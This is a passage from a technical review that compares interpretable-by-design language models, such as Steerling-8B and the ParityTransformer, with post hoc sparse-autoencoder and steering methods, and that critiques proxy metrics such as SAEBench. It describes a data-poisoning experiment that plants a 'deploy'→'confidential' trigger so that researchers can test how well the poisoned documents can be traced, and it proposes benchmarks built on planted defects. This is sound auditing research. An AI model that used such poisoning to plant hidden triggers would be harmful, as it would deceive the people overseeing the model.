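Their concept module sits between the last transformer layer and the final step, which turns the hidden state $h$ (the model's activations at one position) into a score for every possible output token. The module splits the hidden state into three parts:

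$$\bar h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon, \qquad \hat k = \sum_i k_i K_i.$$

The first part, $\hat k$, comes from more than 33,000 labelled concepts. Each has an activation $k_i$ between 0 and 1 and a direction $K_i$ that the model learns. The second part, $\hat u$, has the same form but uses a much larger set of concepts that have no labels. The last part, $\varepsilon$, is whatever remains of $h$. The final step is linear, so the score $s(y)$ for a token $y$ splits in the same way:

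$$s(y) = w_y \cdot \hat k \;+\; w_y \cdot \hat u \;+\; w_y \cdot \varepsilon,$$

where $w_y$ holds the final step's weights for that token. Suppose that "nurse" gets a score of 6, with 3 points from labelled concepts, 2 from unlabelled ones and 1 from the remainder. If 2 of the first 3 points come from a concept called "hospital care", setting that concept to zero and leaving the other parts alone lowers the score to exactly 4.

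The three parts add up to $h$ exactly because $\varepsilon$ is defined as $h - \hat k - \hat u$, so the sum would be exact for almost any choice of concepts. An analyst could write a similar sum for a dense model by training a sparse autoencoder on its last hidden state and keeping the reconstruction error as the remainder. Steerling differs in its training. An automatic annotator labels passages of text with concepts, and the model learns to predict those labels. The developers also randomly drop parts of $\varepsilon$ during training so that the model can't depend on it too heavily.

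To measure the cost, Madsen and colleagues trained two families of models with and without the module, over a thousandfold range of computing power. One family was autoregressive, predicting each token from those before it. The other used diffusion, filling in masked tokens, as Steerling-8B does. They then fitted curves in which the best achievable loss falls in proportion to $C^{\alpha}$, where $C$ is the computing power used. A more negative $\alpha$ means faster improvement:

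| Family | $\alpha$ without the module | $\alpha$ with the module |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 | −0.070 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 |

The researchers conclude that the module imposes a small fixed penalty rather than one that grows with scale. Taken literally, though, the curves suggest that models with the module improve faster as they get larger. The likely reason, according to the researchers, is that the concept library was the same size in every model, so it took up about 89 percent of the parameters at the smallest size and only 4 percent in Steerling-8B. The smallest models with concepts were therefore unusually weak for their size, which makes the curve look steeper. This also means that we can't use the curves to determine precisely how large the penalty is in a large model.

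The curves predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, fairly close to the actual 2.72. But this prediction was for a model with the module, so it doesn't show how well the same model would have done without it. On standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B comes within about 10 percent of the average score of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Those models differ from it in much besides interpretability, so this gap doesn't cleanly measure the effect of interpretability on performance either.

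Madsen and colleagues also make a claim about control, writing that steering "is not possible in other existing models". In the next subsection they call injecting a direction into hidden states a well-established technique and cite four earlier papers on it. Their own method adds a concept's direction, scaled to unit length, to the hidden state at each layer $l$ from some starting layer onwards:

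$$h^{(l)} \leftarrow h^{(l)} + \gamma\, e_c, \qquad e_c = \frac{K_c}{\lVert K_c \rVert},$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength. Researchers perform the same operation on dense models, so the claim is wrong as written.

The defensible version of the claim is that Steerling learns a concept's direction as one of its own parameters, whereas a post hoc analyst has to estimate it from a finished model's activations, and different procedures give different estimates. This could well make steering more reliable. But the concept module uses $K_c$ only after the last layer, and the architecture doesn't ensure that this direction has the same meaning in the earlier layers, where the steering method also adds it. To test whether steering is more reliable, one could steer the same concepts in a model with the module and in its twin without it, using the best extracted directions for the twin. Guide Labs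 trained pairs of models like this for its scaling study.

### Editing a decision against asking for a change

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *IDEA*, tested edits to a model's decisions, which is closer to repair. Their system leaves a language model unchanged but stops it from making the final decision. For a loan application, the language model first proposes yes-or-no factors such as stable employment and good credit history. It then judges how likely approval would be under as many as 256 combinations of them. It answers with phrases from "very unlikely" to "very likely", because language models are more consistent with such phrases than with exact numbers. The system fits a logistic regression to these answers and works out at the same time what number each phrase stands for:

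$$P(\text{approve} \mid f) = \sigma\Bigl(\alpha + \sum_j \beta_j f_j + \sum_{i<j} \gamma_{ij} f_i f_j\Bigr).$$

Here $f_j$ is 1 if factor $j$ holds, $\beta_j$ is that factor's own effect, $\gamma_{ij}$ is the extra effect of factors $i$ and $j$ together, and $\sigma$ converts the total into a probability. When a real application arrives, the language model identifies which factors hold and passes them to the regression. Since the regression makes the decision itself, Rudin's objection to explanations that imitate a separate black box doesn't apply.

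An expert who thinks credit history shouldn't count can set its coefficients to zero. In the researchers' example, this raises the probability of approval from 21.6 to 52.3 percent. The alternative they consider is to tell a language model to ignore credit history, which doesn't guarantee that it will. They report that their own edits exclude a factor perfectly. Their system scored 78.6 percent across five datasets when built on Qwen-3-32B, against 77.9 percent for GPT-5.2 and 68.1 percent for DeepSeek R1.

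The guarantee covers only the regression. If an application doesn't make clear whether the applicant has stable employment, the system prompts the language model for plausible values given everything else in the application, and it deliberately preserves the correlations between factors. A bad credit history could then make stable employment look less likely and so still count against the applicant. This is another form of the concept leakage in the biography example.

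More importantly for a comparison of the two approaches, He and colleagues tested their method against prompting, not against a post hoc method. They set post hoc methods aside, arguing that tools like SHAP explain predictions but cannot modify behaviour. That is true of SHAP, but steering can modify behaviour, and so can SHIFT, which repaired the biography classifier by zeroing features inside it. Their results are a good reason to edit a regression rather than instruct a chatbot, but they don't show whether an edit inside the language model would have done as well.

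### Sparse autoencoders as the opponent

Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, gave post hoc interpretability a more serious chance. Their ParityTransformer has something like a sparse autoencoder built into every layer. Before each feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes every position separately, the model has to replace its activations with a sparse sum of features:

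$$\hat x = \sum_{i \in S} a_i \phi_i,$$

where $S$ is the small set of active features, $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $\phi_i$ is its direction.

Storing a huge list of directions for every layer would take too much memory, so the model computes nearly all of them from the features' index numbers. Each of the $d$ entries in feature $i$'s direction, $\phi_i$, is either $+1/\sqrt d$ or $-1/\sqrt d$. An entry is positive if the binary digits of $i$ assigned to it contain an even number of ones, and negative if they contain an odd number. Feature 5, for example, is 101 in binary, so an entry that uses the first and last digits is positive, and an entry that uses only the first digit is negative. The researchers prove that the overlap between any two directions is at most $2/\sqrt d + 1/d$, or about 0.04 in their larger model, so features interfere with one another very little. The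 directions are fixed before training, but people still have to discover what each feature means.

For opponents, the researchers trained dense models to within 1 percent of the same loss and then trained sparse autoencoders on them. They ran several tests:

- **Changing an answer.** They counted how many features they had to edit to flip the model's output in three behaviours that others had already studied, such as choosing a pronoun of the right gender. The ParityTransformer needed fewer edits in all three.
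- **Steering.** They pushed each model towards chosen concepts, and a language model judged the results. The ParityTransformer reached a peak concept score of about 0.23, against 0.18 for the dense model, and its text stayed fluent at higher strengths.
- **Standard scores.** On SAEBench, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, it did better than both autoencoder designs on two scores and worse on how well a language model could describe its features. The suite also measures the removal of spurious correlations, which is the nearest thing in it to the biography repair, but its developers advise against using that score on models this small because the results are too noisy.
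- **Tracing a planted defect.** They taught a model to follow "deploy" with "confidential" by inserting the pair at 1,024 places in its training text. They then took an example of the behaviour and searched 100 poisoned and 12,800 clean documents for the ones with the most similar internal features.

The last test is the most useful here because tracing bad behaviour to the documents that caused it is part of real debugging. The built-in features were about as good as those from sparse autoencoders, and particularly good in some later layers, but no method found the poisoned documents with high precision. Mack and colleagues reasonably point out that equal performance would still favour built-in features in one way, since they don't require training autoencoders.

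Two design choices probably helped the ParityTransformer. In the first test, the researchers edited only the most influential feed-forward layer, where the ParityTransformer has its bottleneck. Its advantage was smallest on the behaviour that depends mainly on attention, where it has no bottleneck. The researchers also matched the models' capability by stopping the larger dense model when it reached the target loss, after 3 billion tokens of text, while the ParityTransformer needed 20 billion. Stopping early may have left the dense model with less developed features for the autoencoders to find. In the document search, the ParityTransformer's own features were generally better after 20 billion tokens than after 10 billion.

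### Missed medical emergencies

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) came closest to the full test. Medical researchers who had built neither model tested Steerling-8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, a dense model from Alibaba. Both models read 400 descriptions of patients or messages from patients, 144 of which contained a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. Physicians had agreed on the right answers. At first, Steerling-8B caught 51 of the hazards and Qwen caught 65. The researchers then tried to make each model catch the hazards it had missed without losing those it had caught.

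In Steerling-8B, the researchers overwrote the activations of the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard. In Qwen, they tried several post hoc methods. The most successful was a steering vector, which they computed by subtracting Qwen's average activations on missed hazards from its average activations on caught ones. The table gives the strongest setting they reported for each method, along with a control that overwrote random concepts. The Steerling-8B figures cover only the 132 hazards that physicians wrote.

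| Model | Method | Missed hazards corrected | Caught hazards lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | Setting hazard concepts to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling-8B | Setting hazard concepts to high values from successful cases | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
| Steerling-8B | Setting random concepts to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen | Changing sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
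| Qwen | Activation patching | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen | Steering vector | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Taken at face value, the results favor post hoc interpretability, but the experiment has problems on both sides. The steering vector produced a net gain of 15 hazards, while every edit to Steerling-8B did more harm than good.

Steerling-8B could barely do the task even before the edits. Over all 400 cases, the correlation between its answers and the right ones was 0.04, too small to distinguish from chance, compared with 0.28 for Qwen. If it had ignored the edits and answered the 132 cases again at random, flagging the same share as before, it would have "corrected" about 30 of its 85 misses and lost about 30 of its 47 catches. The control with random concepts came very close to those numbers. It's hard to correct a model's errors on a task it can barely do, so a fair test would have started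 with two models of similar ability.

The edits also differed from those that Steerling-8B's developers recommend. Basu and colleagues overwrote the activations of labelled concepts, nearly all of which were already close to zero, and left the unlabelled concepts and the remainder alone. The method that Madsen and colleagues describe adds a concept's direction at many layers and adjusts the strength for each concept. Basu and colleagues may also have misunderstood what the concepts cover. They describe all 33,732 as medical, but Guide Labs drew its library from web pages, code, mathematics and academic writing, so many probably have little to do with medicine.

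The researchers computed the winning method's steering vector from the same 144 hazards on which they tested it, so part of its success may not carry over to new patients. The two counts in the table also exclude the 256 harmless cases, so a method that made Qwen call everything an emergency would get a perfect score. The vector clearly beat a random direction at half strength, but the researchers ran out of computing time before they could run that control at full strength.

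The sparse autoencoder was a poor example of its kind. No ready-made one existed for this model, so the researchers trained their own on only the 400 cases. About 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active on each token, which isn't very sparse. They attribute its failure to later layers compensating for the change. But no answer switched between hazard and harmless under any condition, including the one with random features, and a fault in the code could produce the same result.

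Even the number of errors to repair is uncertain, because the scoring program looked for certain keywords and often missed advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a better program, Qwen's initial detection rate rose from 45 to 73 percent, so about half of its apparent misses may have been scoring errors.

The study's most striking finding is that a probe on Qwen's activations separated hazards from harmless cases almost perfectly. The researchers take this as evidence that the model encodes far more information than its outputs reflect. But physicians had written 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages from patients. The probe could have separated many of the cases by recognising the style of writing, a misleading cue like gender in the biographies.

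For these reasons, we can conclude little from the result about which approach is better for repair. The experiment is still the best template for a future study, because outsiders gave both approaches the same errors and scored them in the same way. With so few others available, people have also begun to cite it for claims it can't support. Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, argues for a third option, models that combine neural networks with explicit symbolic steps. Yang cites Basu and colleagues as evidence both that post hoc steering fails and that a single layer of concepts can't be used to trace a bad output to its cause. The experiment tested whether edits correct errors, but it didn't test whether errors can be traced to their causes.

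### The six comparisons side by side

| Study | Readable model | Opponent | Who chose the opponent | How capability was matched | Outcome and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Weight-sparse transformer | Dense model with the same pruning | Builders of the readable model | Similar pretraining loss | Circuit size: about 16 times smaller in the sparse model |
| Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim | Two weight-sparse transformers | Raw weights of two dense models | Outside researchers | Same architecture for one pair; otherwise unmatched | Weights with a reliable rule: 15.0% and 9.6%, against 1.5% and 0.4% |
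| Madsen and colleagues | Models with a concept module | The same designs without it | Builders of the readable model | Similar ranges of computing power | Loss: a small penalty, hard to measure precisely at large scale |
| He and colleagues | Regression on factors from a language model | Prompted language models | Builders of the readable model | Different language models | Excluding a factor: perfect within the regression, not guaranteed by prompting |
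| Mack and colleagues | ParityTransformer | Dense model with sparse autoencoders | Builders of the readable model | Loss within 1% | Edits and steering: ahead. Tracing poisoned documents: about level |
| Basu and colleagues | Steerling-8B | Qwen with several post hoc methods | Outside researchers | Similar size, unequal ability | Net change in hazards caught: −8 for the best-known edit, +15 for the steering vector |

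Three of the six comparisons used a practical task: excluding a factor from a decision, tracing poisoned documents, and catching missed hazards. Two used post hoc tools meant for changing a model's behaviour, and only Mack and colleagues combined such tools with models of closely matched capability. Only their document search came close to combining a practical task with a strong competing method, and the two sides performed about equally. None of the six had both sides look for a fault they didn't already know about, or had both try to repair the same planted defect.

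## Why the usual published measures cannot rank the two approaches

Few studies compare the two approaches directly, and the scores in ordinary papers can rarely substitute for such comparisons because most of them measure parts that only one kind of system has. It's also unclear how well the scores predict usefulness, even among methods of the same kind.

### Scores that need particular parts

Developers of sparse autoencoders usually report explained variance and sparsity. Explained variance measures how closely the reconstruction $\hat h$ matches the dense model's activations $h$:

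$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\mathbb{E}[h]\rVert^2},$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many tokens. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and an autoencoder that always returns the average activation scores 0. Sparsity, written $L_0$, is the average number of features active on a token. An autoencoder can usually reconstruct better by using more features, so developers compare designs at similar values of $L_0$.

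Good reconstruction and sparsity scores don't guarantee that the features mean anything. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an autoencoder with unlimited features could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly with one feature active at a time. It could do this by keeping a separate feature for every activation, and an analyst would learn nothing from those features.

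A third measure, loss recovered, tests whether the dense model still works when its activations are replaced by the reconstruction:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H_0 - H^*}{H_0 - H_{\text{orig}}}.$$

Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the intact model's error in predicting text, $H^*$ is its error with the reconstruction in place, and $H_0$ is its error with the activations set to zero. If these are 2, 2.4 and 10, zeroing the activations adds 8 points of error, and the reconstruction recovers 7.6 of them, or 95 percent.

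A concept bottleneck has nothing to reconstruct, since its concepts are the model's own variables. Its developers report concept accuracy instead. For $N$ examples and $n$ concepts, this is the share of yes-or-no concept predictions that match the annotators' labels:

$$\text{concept accuracy} = \frac{1}{Nn}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\hat c_{ij} = c_{ij}\bigr].$$

A model that predicts three concepts for each of 1,000 biographies makes 3,000 predictions, and if 2,700 are correct, its accuracy is 90 percent. Calculating this accuracy requires a list of concepts and a prediction for each, and an ordinary sparse autoencoder provides neither. An analyst can search its features after training for the one that best detects "treats patients", but this compares a feature that was not trained to detect that concept with a bottleneck trained on the labels used for scoring.

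Researchers who study circuits report size and faithfulness. Size is a count of the circuit's nodes or edges. A common faithfulness score has the same form as loss recovered:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{M(C) - M(\varnothing)}{M(\text{full}) - M(\varnothing)},$$

where $M$ measures performance on one behaviour with the full model, with only the circuit $C$ left intact, or with every part switched off. Gao and colleagues fixed performance at a target level and compared sizes, which works well when the nodes are of the same kind. It works badly across kinds. An autoencoder feature in a model with 2,304 numbers per activation reads all 2,304 of them, so a circuit of ten features may contain far more computation than a circuit of ten neurons.

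Some measures apply to both approaches. Mack and colleagues could run standard autoencoder tests on their ParityTransformer because its built-in bottlenecks produce sparse features, as autoencoders do. A weight-sparse transformer or an x-ray bottleneck has no comparable list of features to test, at least without further work.

### What Steerling-8B's 87.6 percent means

Steerling-8B illustrates the problem because Madsen and colleagues want to show that a model built to be interpretable really is more interpretable, "in ways one can measure directly". They define four metrics:

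| Metric | What it measures | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | Whether the model detects the concepts that the annotator assigned to a passage | 0.002 |
| Concept independence loss (lower is better) | Linear dependence between the labelled and unlabelled parts of the hidden state | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | Share of an output's score, counted by magnitude, that comes from concepts | 0.876 |
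| Known concept alignment (1 to 5) | Whether a language model thinks the tokens that a concept promotes fit its label | 3.77 |

Concept contribution looks the most like a general measure of interpretability. For an output token $y$, with $\hat k$ from labelled concepts, $\hat u$ from unlabelled ones and $\varepsilon$ as the remainder, it equals

$$\frac{|w_y\cdot\hat k| + |w_y\cdot\hat u|}{|w_y\cdot\hat k| + |w_y\cdot\hat u| + |w_y\cdot\varepsilon|},$$

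averaged over many predictions. Suppose the three terms for "nurse" are 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5. The concept contribution is 3.5/4, or 87.5 percent, almost exactly Steerling-8B's average. But 1.5 of the 3.5 comes from concepts that have no human label. Only half of the total comes from concepts that a person could look up by name.

The absolute values also hide whether the two terms cancel. If the unlabelled term were −1.5, it would cancel most of the labelled one and "nurse" would score only 1.0 in total, but the concept contribution would still be 87.5 percent.

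A dense model has no concept module, so its whole hidden state counts as remainder and it scores zero. It would score zero even if an analyst had found and removed the features that made it misclassify male nurses. But the analyst could easily raise the score by training a sparse autoencoder on the last hidden state and counting its features as unlabelled concepts. If those features supplied 3.6 points out of 4, the dense model's score would rise from 0 to 90 percent, above Steerling's, even though nobody had changed the model or examined any of the features.

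Steerling's developers could raise their own score just as easily by removing $\varepsilon$ from the architecture, which they note makes concept contribution 1.0 "by construction". They kept $\varepsilon$ because removing it reduced capability too much.

Two of the other metrics are hard to interpret even for Steerling alone. For the concept loss, the model first estimates the probability that concept $c$ occurs somewhere in a passage from its activations $k_{c,t}$ at the individual tokens, and then compares that estimate with the label $y_c$, which is 1 if the concept applies and 0 if not:

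$$p_c = 1 - \prod_t (1-k_{c,t}), \qquad \text{loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{c=1}^{n}\bigl[y_c\log p_c + (1-y_c)\log(1-p_c)\bigr].$$

For example, activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 at three tokens give $p_c = 1 - 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.64$. Nearly all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given passage, so even a module that ignores the text can have a low loss. If ten concepts applied to a typical passage, such a module could give every concept the same probability, 10/33,732, and have a loss of about 0.0027. We would need the score of such a baseline to know how good a loss of 0.002 is.

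The independence loss has no natural scale either. It is

$$\frac{1}{d^2(m-1)}\,\lVert \Psi^\top\Phi\rVert_F^2,$$

where $\Phi$ and $\Psi$ hold the labelled and unlabelled parts of the hidden state at $m$ token positions, after subtracting their averages, and $d$ is the length of the hidden state. The norm adds up the squares of all the entries. For a fixed covariance between the two parts, those squares grow with $(m-1)^2$, so the loss grows roughly in proportion to the number of positions in the batch. Another laboratory couldn't tell whether its own model did better than 1.55 without copying Guide Labs' setup.

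Madsen and colleagues also found that their models can rank differently depending on the metric. With the same amount of computing power, larger models trained on less text did better on the concept and independence losses, while smaller models trained on more text did better on alignment.

Good scores also didn't ensure that the concepts could be used to control the model. At the end of its main training run, Steerling-8B already had a concept contribution of 0.851 and an alignment of 3.73, but it didn't steer reliably, and roughly a third of the less common concepts never became active at any steering strength. The developers then trained it further, including short phases in which they injected concepts and rewarded the model for responding. Its steering score rose from 1.02 to 1.15 on a scale from 0 to 2. In a smaller experiment, adding the steering phases to the same recipe raised the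 score from 1.09 to 1.19. Steerling-8B's concept contribution and alignment rose only to 0.876 and 3.77 after the further training, and its concept loss stayed the same, so the original problem would have been hard to detect from the four metrics.

### Good scores from nearly random features

Researchers can test a metric for sparse autoencoders by creating artificial activations whose true features they know. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made activations of 100 numbers each by combining 3,200 random directions, about 20 at a time. They trained four leading autoencoder designs on this data, each with 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time, so the settings matched how the data was made.

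In the more realistic version, some directions occurred far more often than others. All four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance. One of them, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for every input, recovered 43 percent of the true directions, but the other three recovered only 7 to 9 percent. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them, while a related design explained about 67 percent of the variance but closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions.

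Explained variance therefore can't rank even these four autoencoders by how many true features they find. The autoencoders mostly recovered the most common features, which matters for debugging because a fault may depend on a rare one, like the pairing of "deploy" with "confidential" that Mack and colleagues planted. However, the artificial features occurred independently of one another, unlike those of a real model, and TopK's advantage didn't carry over to real language models.

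The true features of a real model are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared normal autoencoders with deliberately handicapped ones. Some had feature directions frozen at random values, and others had a frozen encoder, the part that decides when each feature is active. In a milder version, the directions could change during training but had to stay close to their starting values. If the usual tests reward meaningful features, the handicapped autoencoders should do much worse. The paper's abstract reports that they "match" fully trained ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability (how well a language model can describe the features), 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting concepts with a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts.

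The detailed results are less dramatic. These are for one popular design on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google:

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Concept detection | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions frozen at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

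The headline figures for detection and editing come from two different handicapped autoencoders, and neither matches the trained autoencoder on every measure. The trained autoencoders were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on detection and 20 of 30 on editing, across two autoencoder designs and three layers (two from Gemma-2-2B and one from Llama-3-8B).

The autoencoder that did best on editing was not very random, because its directions only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. Since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$, such a direction can still have a similarity of about 0.6 with some useful direction that training discovers, whereas two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 lowered the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68, and freezing the directions completely lowered it to about 0.55.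 So learning seems to matter for editing.

A narrower but still serious criticism remains. An autoencoder with random directions detects concepts nearly as well as a trained one, probably because almost any concept will match some of its tens of thousands of features by chance. A score of 0.69 on concept detection therefore isn't evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

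### Readable features and useful features

A method might be useful without recovering true features, so researchers have also tested whether more readable features are better for changing a model's behaviour. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three language models, using five designs at six levels of sparsity. Each received two scores:

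- For interpretability, a language model described a feature from examples and then predicted which new texts would activate it. The score was its accuracy.
- For steering, the researchers amplified a feature while the model followed an instruction. A language model rated the result from 0 to 2 on whether the concept appeared, whether the text followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The harmonic mean of the three ratings was the score, so a zero on any of them gave zero overall.

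They then compared the autoencoders in pairs. If every autoencoder has a distinct score on both measures, Kendall's coefficient is

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs ranked the same way} - \text{pairs ranked oppositely}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

Over all 4,005 pairs, $\tau$ was 0.298, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.159 to 0.419. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable autoencoder was also better for steering in about 65 percent of pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

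The relationship depended heavily on sparsity. It was strongest, at 0.54, for autoencoders with about 50 active features per token, and slightly negative for those with about 520 or 820. But each of these groups had only 15 autoencoders, so the negative values could easily be due to chance. The advice to prefer readable autoencoders may be useful only for very sparse ones.

Wang and colleagues next chose features by their effect, amplifying each one and measuring how much this changed the concentration of the model's next-token predictions. Steering with the features that had the largest effects scored about 53 percent higher than steering with features chosen by the best earlier method. After this step, the correlation with interpretability fell to about zero. But their outline of the method describes this second correlation as one between interpretability and the gain from selection. An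 autoencoder that already steered well had less to gain, so the result doesn't show that more interpretable autoencoders ended up no better at steering.

Steering is also only part of debugging. An analyst who already knows that gender is the problem can choose features by their measured effects and ignore their descriptions, but one who doesn't know what is wrong has to recognise suspicious features, as the researchers did with SHIFT. Interpretability scores might predict success at that task much better than they predict success at steering. One could test this by giving people autoencoders with different scores and counting how many planted defects they find.

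### The test closest to repair

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench because they doubted that explained variance and sparsity were enough to evaluate sparse autoencoders. The suite has eight metrics, and they used it to evaluate more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs. Besides reconstruction, it measures how well individual features detect concepts and how cleanly the autoencoder separates concepts. One test checks whether an intervention can make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer that Parisians speak French. Another looks for gaps in a feature, such as a "starts with S" feature that fails to activate on a few arbitrary words because other features activate on them instead.

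The wider set of tests changed the ranking. Matryoshka, a design that trains nested groups of features, did slightly worse than its rivals on the traditional measures but was best on five of the eight metrics in the usual range of sparsity. Researchers who looked only at reconstruction might have rejected it.

SAEBench also contains an automated version of the SHIFT repair, called spurious correlation removal. It trains a classifier that relies on a misleading cue such as gender, zeroes the $N$ features most associated with the cue, and measures how much the classifier improves. This test is one of the least reliable in the suite, according to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), an audit by one of SAEBench's developers.

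Chanin saved autoencoders at many points during training and scored each version. With $N = 500$, the repair score fell as training went on, as though an untrained autoencoder were better. With $N = 10$, it still fell for two of the four autoencoders. On artificial data, he built a perfect autoencoder from the true features, and 11 of 35 trained autoencoders got a higher repair score than the perfect one. At $N = 500$, autoencoders that recovered the true features better tended to get lower repair scores (rank correlation −0.64).

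One likely reason is that the test fixes the number of features to remove. If a perfect autoencoder has a single feature for gender, removing ten features deletes that one and nine others that the classifier may need. A person doing the repair would have removed only the gender feature. If this explanation is right, the failure comes from the automated procedure and is weak evidence about SHIFT as Marks and colleagues ran it, with someone judging each feature.

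Small differences on these tests also mean very little. Chanin trained four variants of Matryoshka three times each, from different random starting points. On the repair score with $N = 10$, a different variant scored highest in each of the three rounds. The most reliable test was an expanded version of concept detection with 113 datasets instead of 5, but even it separated similar designs poorly. It also measures only whether features can detect a concept, not whether they can be used to repair a model.

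If autoencoder researchers can't reliably rank four variants of one design by a repair score, that score is a poor basis for choosing between autoencoders and built-in features.

### What papers report

Researchers could avoid some of these problems by testing their methods on people doing a real task, but few do. Suh, Smith and colleagues worked with a professional librarian to find 18,254 papers containing keywords related to explainability and interpretability (*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, 2025). Only 253 used terms suggesting that people took part in an evaluation, and 128 of those, or 0.7 percent of the total, reported some form of human study.

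The true share of human studies among papers that propose a new explanation method is probably higher, because a keyword search also catches papers that only apply a standard tool to, say, medical data, and misses user studies described in unexpected words. But a human study needn't involve debugging, and one that asks people which of two explanations they prefer would presumably count. So the share of papers that test whether an explanation helps someone fix a model may be even smaller.

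Karvonen and colleagues report that papers on new sparse autoencoder designs typically present the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction as their main result, while tests of interpretability are often secondary or inconclusive. Researchers can evidently publish with such results, so they have little reason to spend months on a study with users.

There are some signs that conferences now value criticism of these measures. ICML published the SAEBench paper in 2025 and had *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* on its 2026 programme. But authors would be forced to change their experiments only if conferences rejected papers that depend on these measures. The count by Suh and colleagues dates from March 2025, so it can't show whether such rejections have begun. Repeating the count for papers that introduced a method in 2026 would show whether they have.

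### When a proxy is good enough

The main argument for proxy metrics is speed. SAEBench's developers required every evaluation to finish within one or two hours per autoencoder, run from a single script and give reproducible results. Gao and colleagues needed about a day to interpret one circuit by hand. At that rate, one researcher would need most of a working year to interpret one circuit for each of SAEBench's 200 autoencoders. Developing a new design would be impractical if every change of setting required a study like that. Other laboratories can also reproduce an automated score more easily than a result that depends on who the analysts were.

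Chanin makes the best argument for this way of working. New designs usually come from many small improvements, which add up to a large one if a proxy ranks the candidates correctly. If the proxy ranks them wrongly, researchers spend their effort on changes that only look better, and may discard changes that help.

So the defence holds when a team is comparing versions of one method, the proxy has predicted success on the real task for methods of that kind, and the differences are larger than the noise. Doshi-Velez and Kim included the second condition in their original account of evaluation without people. On the third, Chanin reports that two single runs of the repair test with $N = 10$ on a widely used autoencoder must differ by about 0.03 for the difference to be reliable, while the large concept-detection test can detect differences of 0.008 with five features. A team should also check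 the proxy again after optimising for it, because a change in architecture can raise a score like concept contribution to 100 percent while making the model less capable.

Comparing a concept bottleneck with a sparse autoencoder fails the first condition. Converting each side's proxy into a prediction about a shared task would require running that task many times on both kinds of model. For instance, researchers could measure how many planted defects people find at different levels of concept accuracy for one and explained variance for the other. The task results would then be enough to compare the two approaches without the proxies.

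Proxies would still affect which models teams enter in such a study. A bottleneck team would probably enter its model with the highest concept accuracy, and a post hoc team its autoencoder with the best reconstruction. But on the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues, an autoencoder that found 43 percent of the true features scored no better on reconstruction than one that found 8 percent. If the post hoc team entered the worse one and lost, people might blame the whole approach rather than the choice of autoencoder. Each team should therefore choose its entry using a small practice version of the repair task, with different faults from those in the final test.

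## Why debugging benchmarks seldom admit both kinds of model

Several research groups have built shared debugging tasks. They plant a known defect in a model and measure whether a person or a program can find it. But most of these benchmarks are model-based, meaning that the organisers train the model and give entrants the weights to try their tools on.

An interpretable-by-design method changes how a model is trained, so its developers cannot apply it to a finished model. If the organisers hand out a dense classifier of biographies, a concept bottleneck team could train a bottleneck to copy its outputs. Rudin's objection would then apply, because the copy might use different cues from the original. The team could instead fine-tune the classifier into a more readable form, as Draye and colleagues did with a language model's attention heads, but the extra training might weaken the defect the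 team is looking for.

Organisers have a good reason to give every entrant the same trained model. Differences between entrants' results then can't come from differences between models, which makes a model-based benchmark the better choice for comparing two post hoc tools.

A benchmark open to both approaches would have to be recipe-based. The organisers would supply four things:

- training data, from which each team gets its own model
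- a planted defect somewhere in that data
- a sealed answer, which the teams don't see until the audits are over
- a rule for matching capability, so that neither team audits a much weaker model

A team that holds the poisoned data could search it for suspicious patterns without looking at any model. To prevent this, the organisers could collect each team's training code, run it on the hidden data and return only the trained model. This would work better for Steerling-8B, whose concept labels come from a program, than for a bottleneck model that needs people to label the training examples.

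### Planted defects in image classifiers

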